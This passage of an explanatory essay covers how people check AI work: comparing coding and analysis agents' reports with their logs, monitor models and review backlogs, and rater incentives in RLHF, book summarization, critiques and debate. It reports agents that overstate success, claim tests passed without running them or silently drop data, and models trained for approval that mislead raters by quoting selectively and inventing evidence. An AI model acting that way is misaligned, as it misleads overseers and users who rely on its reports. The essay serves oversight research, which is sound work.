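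The strict program confirmed only about a quarter of the numbers, though human annotators could trace 57% to 72% of the ones it left unconfirmed. A city that automatically deleted every unconfirmed claim would lose many correct ones. A second judge, which used a different model and setup, graded 30 of the papers and passed twice as many as the original judge.

The city needs human labels to learn which kind of judge it has, and some must be for claims that the judge passed. Suppose the judge flags 1,560 of the 20,000 claims from 1,000 hearings, and reviewers find that 800 of the flags are real errors. They also check 300 random claims from the 18,440 that the judge passed, which costs about $405. If all 300 are correct, then by the rule of three there are probably no more than about 184 errors among the passed claims, so the judge has probably caught at least 81% of all errors. If nine of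 the 300 are wrong, about 550 errors remain, and the judge has caught only about 59%. If reviewers checked only the flagged claims, they would find the same 800 errors in both cases.

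## Checking an AI agent's report against its log

Suppose the city surveys residents about the battery plant, and a city analyst gives the 2,000 replies to an AI agent. An hour later, the agent reports in one paragraph that the analysis is finished and that 58% of respondents support the plant. She did not watch the agent work, but she has the agent log, a step-by-step record of its messages, tool calls and results.

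### What the log contains

Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, its US counterpart and several other organizations wrote *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide to reading these logs. According to the guide, a log can include the instructions the model received, its replies and sometimes its reasoning, the commands it ran and their output, and details such as times and error codes.

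An agent's report is in some ways easier to check than a summary of a video. Software records each command as the agent runs it, so there are no speech recognition errors, and the analyst can search the exact text. She can also rerun some steps. If she runs the agent's script on the same file, she should get 58% again. Other steps can't be repeated this way, because a website may have changed or the agent may have overwritten a file.

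Checking an agent's report against its log is harder in other ways. The evidence for a single decision may be spread over an instruction, a script, a line of output and a sentence in the report, with hundreds of steps in between. The agent is also reporting on its own work, so if it misreads an error message while working, it will probably repeat the mistake in its report.

### An analysis that dropped 600 replies

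Suppose the survey agent's log has 400 turns and 40,000 words. At turn 130, the agent ran a script that removed every reply with a blank answer. The output at turn 131 shows 1,400 remaining rows. At turn 310, the agent calculated that 812 of these 1,400 people, or 58%, support the plant. The report does not mention the 600 removed replies.

Most of those 600 people had skipped a question about income but answered the one about the plant. If all 600 gave a view on the plant and 180 of them support it, total support is 992 out of 2,000, or 49.6%, which is no longer a majority. Dropping incomplete replies can be reasonable, but the analyst would want to make that choice herself.

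If she checks only the 58%, she will find the calculation at turn 310 and may conclude that the report is right. Reading the whole log would take 160 minutes at 250 words a minute. A better check is to compare the number of replies she supplied with the number in the final calculation, which takes a minute or two. She can then delete one line from the script and run it again.

This omission takes much less work to find than the commissioner's disclosure about her brother's land, because analysts know that data often go missing and can check the row count in the log. Other decisions don't change the row count. If the agent counted "no opinion" as support, for example, the analyst would have to read the code to find out.

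### How often agents' reports are wrong

Most of the evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports with their logs. The reports came from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and agents. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the log supported.

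The team also classified 339 faulty claims that agents admitted to after a user objected. In 69% of them, the agent overstated its success. One agent reported "Done" after passing 225 tests and uploading its changes, but it had uploaded them to the wrong place. A reader who found the passing tests and the upload in the log could easily have accepted the claim.

Sorting out an admitted error took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6 minutes). These times exclude the gaps in which users read and typed, so they don't measure how much time users lost to the errors. They also cover only errors that a user noticed.

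*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measured how much of the log agents' final reports covered in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. Agents took a median of 59 actions and made a median of four claims in the report. On average, the claims referred to 9% of the actions. A reader can't tell from the report alone which of the other actions mattered. In one audited case from *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), all three attempts to answer a question about an agent's test scripts from its report failed, while all three attempts with the full record succeeded.

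Some claims had no matching action. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36%. An LLM judge had accepted 67% of the same claims. The sample favored difficult cases, so neither figure applies to reports in general.

Reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. The measure is coarse, since it sorts all actions into six types, but the pattern is a reason for the analyst to compare the report with the commands rather than with the plan. If the survey agent's plan was "clean the data, then calculate support", its report may match the plan and still leave out what the agent did to clean the data.

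### Which logs to read and how much of each

An organization that runs thousands of agents cannot read every log. Dubois and colleagues advise reading some transcripts in full and only the start and end of others, so that reviewers cover more transcripts in the same time. Reviewers can choose transcripts at random or deliberately mix long and short runs, successes and failures, and results close to the pass mark. Rare but important cases should make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set of logs. For example, if 5% of a chatbot's conversations involve mental health crises, more than 5% of the transcripts reviewers read should come from that group.

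For agents, the guide suggests looking at runs that produced tool errors or nearly reached their length limit. It also suggests looking at successful runs with suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found an unintended shortcut.

When something in a log looks interesting, reading about five turns before and after it can be more helpful than reading the entire transcript. In the survey log, those 11 turns are roughly 1,100 words and take four to five minutes to read. The analyst would see the script and the drop from 2,000 rows to 1,400. She should also read the beginning and end of the log, because her original instructions are at turn 1 and the calculation is at turn 310.

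The reviewer also has to find the interesting turn in the log. In the guide's worked example, researchers looked for cases where a model had refused to do a cybersecurity task. Searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few, but the models had also phrased refusals in many other ways. Keyword search therefore works better for commands, which have a fixed spelling, than for an agent's prose. The researchers then used a language model to find refusals. For such searches, the guide recommends requiring the model to cite line numbers, because models sometimes report content that isn't in the log.

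Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that much of what people know about log analysis comes from informal experiments and anecdotes. They did not measure how many problems a reviewer finds by reading five turns of context instead of ten, or how much time this saves.

### Studies of people reading logs

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of people checking agents' work. Participants missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long lists of actions. Summarizing groups of steps shortened the lists but could hide errors. Many participants did the task themselves in the browser provided, which suggests that repeating a short task can be more appealing than reading how an agent did it. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's account of this work, an interface designed to help people find errors raised their confidence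 more than their accuracy.

Better displays can speed up simple lookups. In *AgentGUI* (2026), eight participants answered questions about two agent runs, using a new interface for one and a dashboard with the same categories of information for the other. With the new interface, they were 59 seconds faster on questions about how the agent had spent its time and 74 seconds faster on questions about the files it had produced. They were also faster on three other types of question, but those differences could be due to chance. Finding a file is easier than judging whether a report is right, so a better display may not save as much time on every check.

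Other tools connect an overview to the underlying steps. *Transect* (2026) describes a timeline of an agent's activity from which reviewers can open the matching part of the transcript. *Atlas* (2026) describes a step-by-step walkthrough of research runs, with a card for each step that shows the agent's reasons, the files it used and the options it set aside. In the 28 runs prepared for its user study, agents worked for an average of 84 minutes and set aside or postponed about 28 options per run. Reviewing those options for one minute each would take almost half an hour per run.

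### Can a model find the decisions worth checking?

Instead of reading the log herself, the analyst could have a second model, called a monitor, pick out the decisions she should look at. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test of this called AgentMonBench. They too use dropped records to illustrate the problem, but the test itself covers software. It has three sets of 100 examples:

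- In SpecGAP, the researchers deleted several requirements from a program's description. The monitor has to find behavior in the code that the description no longer covers, such as a rule for scoring unanswered questions.
- In SilentSwap, they made five changes to each program that alter its behavior but still pass its existing tests. The monitor has to find the changes.
- In FeedbackTrace, the monitor reads the log of a real SWE-chat session up to the point where the user objected to something the agent had done. Without seeing the objection, it has to identify the decision and cite one or two log entries as evidence.

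FeedbackTrace is closest to the analyst's problem. Its logs average about 54,000 tokens, or roughly 40,000 words. The longest has about 327,000 tokens and would take a person 16 hours to read.

The team also developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, a way of rearranging a log before the monitor reads it, using ordinary software rather than a language model. The software first cuts the log into small units, such as a paragraph of the agent's reply or a command with its result. Each unit keeps its exact text, an identifier and its position in the log. The software then groups the units into "behaviors", each consisting of a user's request, the agent's actions in response and what the agent said about them. Finally, it groups the behaviors by task and links tasks that refer to each other or follow one another.

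In the survey example, the request to measure support, the script that removed 600 replies, the output of 1,400 rows and the reported 58% could appear together. The monitor could cite turn 131 so the analyst could go straight to it. For program code, the software instead groups each result with the conditions and operations that lead to it.

The researchers tested eight models with the original material and with the graph, and the table gives results for five. The first two columns show how accurately the monitor located the relevant code, and the last shows the share of sessions in which it cited at least one correct log entry. Each cell gives the result without the graph, followed by the result with it.

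| Monitor | SpecGAP | SilentSwap | FeedbackTrace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.50 → 0.57 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 55% → 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.37 → 0.41 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 48% → 60% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.50 → 0.60 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 55% → 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 51% → 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.17 → 0.36 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 34% → 37% |

All eight models improved on all three measures. The graph helped less with describing the decision in FeedbackTrace, where the best score was 0.52 out of 1 and one model did slightly worse than before. The monitors ran with reasoning off or set to low, and stronger models are now available, so these scores probably understate what a monitor can do today.

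Long logs were harder for the monitors too. On average, three models cited a correct entry in 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third to 53%. Sun and colleagues examined the cases where these three models failed with the graph and found that the monitor had the complete evidence every time. It had not identified which decision mattered, so better search would not have fixed those failures.

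In a separate test of false alarms, the researchers mixed 50 sessions that contained a decision worth raising with 50 that did not. With the graph, GLM-5.3 flagged 54% of the first group and 16% of the second. Without it, the model flagged 46% and 36%. GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 94% of the first group, but also 84% of the second, so its flags were of little use.

Suppose a city has 1,000 agent logs, 100 of which contain such a decision. At GLM-5.3's rates, the city would get 370 flags without the graph, 46 of them correct, and 198 with it, 54 of them correct. Using the graph would find eight more problems and, if a person needs five minutes per flag, save about 14 hours of review. This is only an illustration, because Sun and colleagues scored machine monitors and did not measure how much time the graph saves people.

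They also tried the graph in five research tasks with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex did each task once as usual and once with a procedure that made it check its work against the log and the code. In one task, Codex tested whether extra training data improved a classifier. Without the procedure, it reported a gain of 3.3 percentage points. With the procedure, it found that eight of the 80 extra examples were altered copies of data reserved for testing, and rejected the gain. In four of the five tasks, the ordinary report left out the main problem. In the fifth, Codex had to choose between two measures of success and mentioned its assumption only after choosing. Each task had only one pair of runs, so some of these differences could be luck.

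### How long flagged problems wait for a person

After a monitor flags an agent's action, the agent may keep working until a person reviews it. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed that AI companies disclose how long they take to review and fix flagged actions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) calls this measure "time-to-review-and-patch" and defines it as the sum of three delays: from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to the start of human review, and from the start of review to the fix.

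OpenAI disclosed an incident in which its monitoring system flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run 2.5 hours after the review began. Most of the total, about 2 hours and 48 minutes, came after the flag had been noticed, so hiring more people to watch for flags would have made little difference. But this is a single incident, and the times come from the company itself.

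Pistillo and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week on its most-used internal platform, and after automated filtering, people review about 50. Anthropic says people almost always review them within a week of the transcript. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so people review roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. The figures don't include how long a reviewer spends on each transcript, so they can't be used to calculate the cost of a review.

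If an incident produced 5,000 flags and staff could review only 50 a week, clearing them would take 100 weeks. During that time, agents could cause further damage and trigger more flags. Because of this projected backlog, Pistillo and colleagues suggest that governments treat a sharp rise in review time as a warning sign.

This calculation is weak because it treats the 50 reviews a week that Anthropic reported as the most its staff could do. Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags a week, so another 5,000 would add only 5%. The backlog would arise only if far more flags than usual passed the automated filter and needed human review. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that staff could work faster in an emergency, but doubt that this would be enough in a severe one.

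Clearing a backlog of *B* flags takes *B*/(*c* − *a*) weeks, where *c* is the number of flags staff can review each week and *a* is the number of new flags that need review each week. If 50 new flags arrive each week and staff can review only 50, the backlog never shrinks. If the company can raise its capacity to 500 a week by moving people from other work, it clears 5,000 flags in about 11 weeks. A company could disclose *c* and *a* along with its review times so that outsiders would know how large a surge it could handle.

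Measuring only review time could also encourage carelessness, because staff can shorten it by closing flags after a quick glance. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies also plant known flaws in agents' work and report the share that neither the monitors nor the human reviewers catch.

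## Training and overseeing AI through summaries people cannot fully check

When a company trains a model on people's ratings of its summaries, an error that a reviewer misses affects what the model writes next as well as the summary being rated. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare the model's outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Training then adjusts the first model so that the reward model scores its outputs higher.

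Suppose the vendor of the hearing summarizer asks raters to score summaries from 1 to 7 and gives them ten minutes for each. A rater can read the summary, judge whether it is clear and specific, and replay two or three passages, but she can't watch all three hours of video. Training on these scores therefore rewards clarity, specific detail, and accuracy in the passages raters check. An invented noise limit of 55 decibels may raise the score, because it makes the summary look more precise and few raters will search the recording for it.

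### When an unsupported claim still pays

Suppose an unsupported claim raises a summary's score by *g*, and a rater who catches it deducts *P* points. If raters check a random fraction *f* of the claims and recognize wrong ones with sensitivity *s*, the average deduction is *f* × *s* × *P*. Adding the claim still pays as long as

*g* > *f* × *s* × *P*.

If raters check two of a summary's 20 claims and recognize 70% of the wrong ones they check, they catch 7% of wrong claims. An invented figure that adds half a point to the score then raises the expected score unless the deduction for a caught error is more than 7.1 points. The largest possible deduction on a scale from 1 to 7 is six points, so even giving the lowest score to every summary with a known error doesn't remove the incentive to invent figures. If raters check three claims, a deduction of 4.8 points is enough, but that is harsh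 for a summary with 19 correct claims.

The example assumes that training responds to the average score, and that raters never reject correct claims and are equally likely to check any claim. The last assumption is probably the weakest. If raters always check votes and dollar amounts but never check anything else, *f* is 1 for those claims and 0 for all others. Training can then make the model reliable about votes but not about noise limits, without anyone intending it. If raters sometimes reject correct claims, larger deductions also make vague summaries safer than specific ones.

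For omissions, *f* is the share of the recording that raters review. If they check only the claims in the summary, the model is never penalized for leaving out the commissioner's disclosure about her brother's land.

### Summaries of summaries

OpenAI researchers tried to solve the time problem by giving raters less to read. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3 to summarize books, mostly novels, that averaged more than 100,000 words. The model could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, so they divided the task:

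1. Software cuts the book into chunks of about 600 tokens, or 450 words. An average book has about 200 chunks.
2. The model summarizes each chunk in at most 128 tokens. For context, it also receives as many of its summaries of earlier chunks as will fit.
3. Software joins 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarizes the joined text.
4. The process repeats until one summary is left, usually after three rounds of merging.

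People wrote example summaries for individual steps and compared pairs of model summaries of the same input. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons and used it to train the summarizer. At every level, raters judged a summary only against the text the model had received for that step. At the lowest level that text was a passage from the book, but at higher levels it was the model's own earlier summaries.

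This saved a great deal of time. Reading a chunk took about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries took 1.5. Raters usually compared three summaries of the same chunk, which brought the average down to 1.8 minutes per comparison. Reading a whole book took them more than 12 hours, and writing a summary took another hour. In the time that 100,000 examples and comparisons took, they could have summarized at most 2,000 whole books.

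Wu and colleagues tested the model on 40 popular books from 2020 that it had not seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but they were much better on average.

The model's whole-book summaries also scored significantly lower than its summaries at any single step, which the researchers attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next. The feedback became less reliable at higher levels because raters agreed less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent. Training on steps from the whole book gave no better results than training only on the first dozen or so chunks and their merged summary.

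### How errors pass upward

In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter shows he wants a dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he proposed marriage. A rater at the next level sees the proposal in the input and has no reason to doubt it, so if the merged summary repeats it, she should rate that summary as accurate.

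Merging can also produce summaries that contradict themselves. In the model's summary of the novel *In an Instant*, a character called Mo dies in a crash but later attends a wedding. According to the human-written summary, the girl who dies is Finn, and she watches over her family as a ghost. Readers of the book gave the model's summary an overall score of 2.

A fact can disappear even when every step is reasonable. The transcript of the planning hearing, divided in the same way, would produce about 60 chunk summaries, five merged summaries and one final summary. The chunk with the commissioner's disclosure covers three minutes, so its summary would probably mention her brother's land. The merged summary has to fit a dozen chunk summaries into about 144 words and may leave the land out. A rater who compares the final summary with the five merged ones would then find nothing missing. If each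 of the three steps keeps an important fact 90% of the time, 27% of such facts will be missing from the final summary.

Some important points never appear in any chunk summary. Suppose the developer's lawyer avoids saying six times during the three hours who would pay for a battery fire. Each evasion is too minor to report, but the six together may be the most important thing about his testimony. Wu and colleagues describe the same problem in novels, where small signs of love or resentment can build up over a whole book. Their raters complained that many summaries missed the essence of the story. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned his presidency.

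A reader can still use the intermediate summaries to trace an isolated claim back to the original passage. She can also look for omissions by reading all 60 chunk summaries, which would take about 23 minutes, compared with 120 to play the hearing. She would find the disclosure if its chunk summary mentioned it, but she would miss a pattern like the lawyer's evasions unless the chunk summaries recorded them.

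Current models can process the transcript of a whole hearing at once, so they can now avoid misreading a passage for lack of context, but human raters have the same limits as in 2021.

### Critiques that tell raters where to look

A model can also help raters by pointing out possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked participants to find as many flaws as they could in short summaries, each covering one aspect of a text. Some participants also saw eight critiques written by the model, such as one noting something the summary should have mentioned. All participants could read the texts, which had 2,048 to 3,840 tokens, equivalent to 10 to 19 minutes of speech.

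People who saw the model's critiques reported about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. Most of the model's critiques were about missing content. People might have accepted wrong critiques, so the researchers also used summaries whose writers had deliberately hidden a flaw. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The researchers judged a similar share of each group's critiques valid, 71% with help and 73% without.

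This raises *s* in the incentive condition. If raters examine every summary and catch 27% of such flaws, the deduction must be at least 3.7 times the gain. If they catch 45%, it must be at least 2.2 times the gain.

People took slightly longer when they had the critiques because they had more flaws to write down, and the task took at most about ten minutes anyway. Saunders and colleagues warn that results may differ on tasks that are hard for people to evaluate. They also found signs that their models could recognize some poor summaries without being able to name the flaw, and larger models did not clearly close this gap.

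For a recording, critiques could help most with omissions if they gave the missing fact and its timestamp. The experiment doesn't test this, because its raters could read the whole source in 15 minutes. It also doesn't show whether a critique model would find the disclosure in a three-hour recording.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot read

The judge in the debate experiments has not seen the source, as in the reporter's case. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used difficult questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. Two people who had the story argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. A judge who could not open the story read their arguments, asked questions and decided when to stop. The debaters could quote up to 250 characters per turn, and software highlighted the quotations so that the judge knew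 they were genuine.

The study compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questioned a single expert who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The debates were shorter and revealed 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultancies. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest expert. An opponent in a debate has a reason to provide that evidence.

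When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage over consultancy (78% correct, compared with 80%). GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as people did, and it argued poorly for wrong answers.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported better results with AI debaters on the same kind of question. The debater model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with only the question and answers.

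With language models as judges, the researchers also varied how persuasive the AI experts were. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. The consultant result is a reason to worry about training a single summarizer to please raters, since the summarizer also has no opponent. But the experiment overstates the risk in ordinary use, because the consultants had to argue for falsehoods half the time and few summarizers are instructed to do that.

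The verified quotations probably matter a lot. Khan and colleagues say that without them, a dishonest debater could invent a different story that the judge could not disprove. For a hearing, software can verify quotations only against a transcript, which may be wrong. Debaters could instead give the judge short clips to play, but none of these experiments tested that.

Debate also takes time. The human debates and consultancies averaged about 1,000 words, or four minutes of reading, on one question each. The reporter would need 80 minutes to read 20 debates, but only about 54 minutes to check all 20 claims against the recording, at the average given earlier. Debate makes more sense for a claim such as "most commissioners opposed the plant", which she would otherwise have to play the whole hearing to check.

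### What later experiments found

Newer results are mixed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the researchers gave about half of the judges a false starting belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it, but went from 51% to 49% with a single consultant.

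The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve, and its final accuracy was only moderately above the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers instead asked about a related point after the debate, accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but that change could easily be due to chance. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could also be due to chance. The debaters had no hidden source to quote, so this experiment is further from the reporter's problem than the two with stories.

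*Confirmation bias* (2025) raises a more basic objection to the comparison with consultancy. In its two studies, people with extra assistance did no better overall than people who only consulted a modern model that gave its own answer. The researchers knew of no public test with human judges and a leading model in which any such oversight method had beaten this simpler approach. Carro and colleagues' later result does not fill that gap, because they assigned their consultant an answer. However, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate beat consultancy for all five types of judge it tested.

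Researchers have also begun to train models through debate. Carro and colleagues cite one study in which training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. They cite a 2026 study as the first evidence that debate training reduces such exploitation compared with ordinary training on AI feedback. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites an analysis of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in skill between the supervisor and the supervised system, but success in all four games fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

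### Training against raters who run out of time

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training for human approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. One model answered questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

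At 250 words a minute, a person can read about a fifth of a story in three minutes, but less than 3% of the transcript of the three-hour hearing.

The researchers trained the story model separately with two reward models, one based on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, which imitated the simple tests people tend to write. The table shows how people's judgments changed after training.

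| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers that people approved | All judgments that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% |
| Stories, general preferences | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 30% → 48% | 31% → 46% |

After training, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers barely became more accurate. People put no less effort into evaluating the trained models' answers. The model trained to answer questions about stories quoted selectively and invented convincing evidence. It also contradicted itself less. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote.

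These results suggest that training can change the share of wrong answers that reviewers catch, which the incentive condition treats as fixed. In the first row, that share fell from 59% to 35%, which raises the deduction needed to discourage a wrong answer from 1.7 to 2.9 times the gain. Wen and colleagues also warn that developers who spot-check a few outputs may be misled in the same way as the raters.

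However, the experiment had serious flaws. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* and found that the software had cut the stories so short during training that 86–88% of questions could not be answered from what remained. The story model could therefore rarely learn the right answer. The reward models did not receive the stories at all, so they could not recognize the right answer.

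They then repeated the general-preferences version of the training with a newer model, the full stories and several other fixes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original. With the newer model but without the full stories, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or retrain the other two versions. They accept that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback. But they object that the original experiment probably exaggerates the effect in ordinary training. The people in the study did approve more wrong answers, but the figures in the table are not a reliable estimate of how much ordinary training would mislead them.

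A reward model without access to the story can only judge whether an argument sounds right, and a rater who has not watched the hearing is in nearly the same position. The failed replication is therefore a reason to give raters, and the models that imitate them, access to the source. Unlike the story model in the original experiment, the summarizer would normally have the whole transcript, so it could at least learn to be accurate if accuracy earned a higher score.

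### Is it enough to check the disputed points?

People may need to check very little if another model is rewarded for exposing errors. Suppose one model writes the hearing summary and a rival model earns points for each error it can prove. If they disagree about two of the 20 claims, the reporter plays only the passages for those two, which takes about five minutes instead of 54. The first model could also make fewer errors in the other 18 claims because the rival might expose them. This works if refuting a false claim is easier than defending it, which is the central assumption behind debate.

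A rival AI can sometimes make a claim about the whole recording quick to check. If the summary says that exactly forty residents spoke against the plant, the rival only has to point to a forty-first to disprove it. The reporter can verify that person in a minute or two, provided she can also confirm the other forty from a list. But if the rival finds nobody, she has to trust that it searched properly.

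Mathematical work on debate describes conditions under which a few human judgments are enough to catch a wrong claim. The guarantees in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person does the check incorrectly. If both rates are 10%, a false claim could survive a single check almost one time in five. Nobody has measured these rates for claims about long recordings.

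Disputes don't help when both models make the same mistake. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) assumes that a judge almost always accepts an answer that two AI advisers agree on. This is realistic for a busy reporter, but she then also accepts their shared errors, such as a wrong figure from the same faulty transcript or an omission that neither model treats as important.

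Misleading selection of evidence is harder to deal with than a false quotation. The summary could accurately quote the developer's offer, the noise study and two friendly residents, yet leave readers thinking the hearing went well for the developer. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that the choice and framing of evidence can influence the judge even if an oversight method requires accurate reports and reaches the correct verdict. A rival could reply by quoting the hostile residents, but the reporter would then have two accurate selections and no passage that shows which is more representative.

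Random checks of claims have the same weakness, because every quotation in a selective summary passes. A vendor could instead have raters watch the full recording for a random sample of summaries and score omissions and overall balance as well as individual claims. Wen and colleagues provide some support for training on more careful judgments. When they rewarded correctness itself, the model became more accurate, and its remaining wrong answers misled people far less often.

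Full viewings are expensive, but raters don't need to do one for every summary. Watching one hearing in 50 adds an average of 2.4 minutes per summary. If these are the only checks and raters recognize 80% of the problems, however, the deduction has to be more than 62 times the gain. A half-point gain would need a deduction of 31 points, and deductions that rare and large would make training erratic and greatly magnify the effect of a rater's mistake. Watching one hearing in five lowers the necessary deduction to just over three points, which fits on the seven-point scale, but takes an average of 24 minutes per summary, or $12 at $30 an hour.
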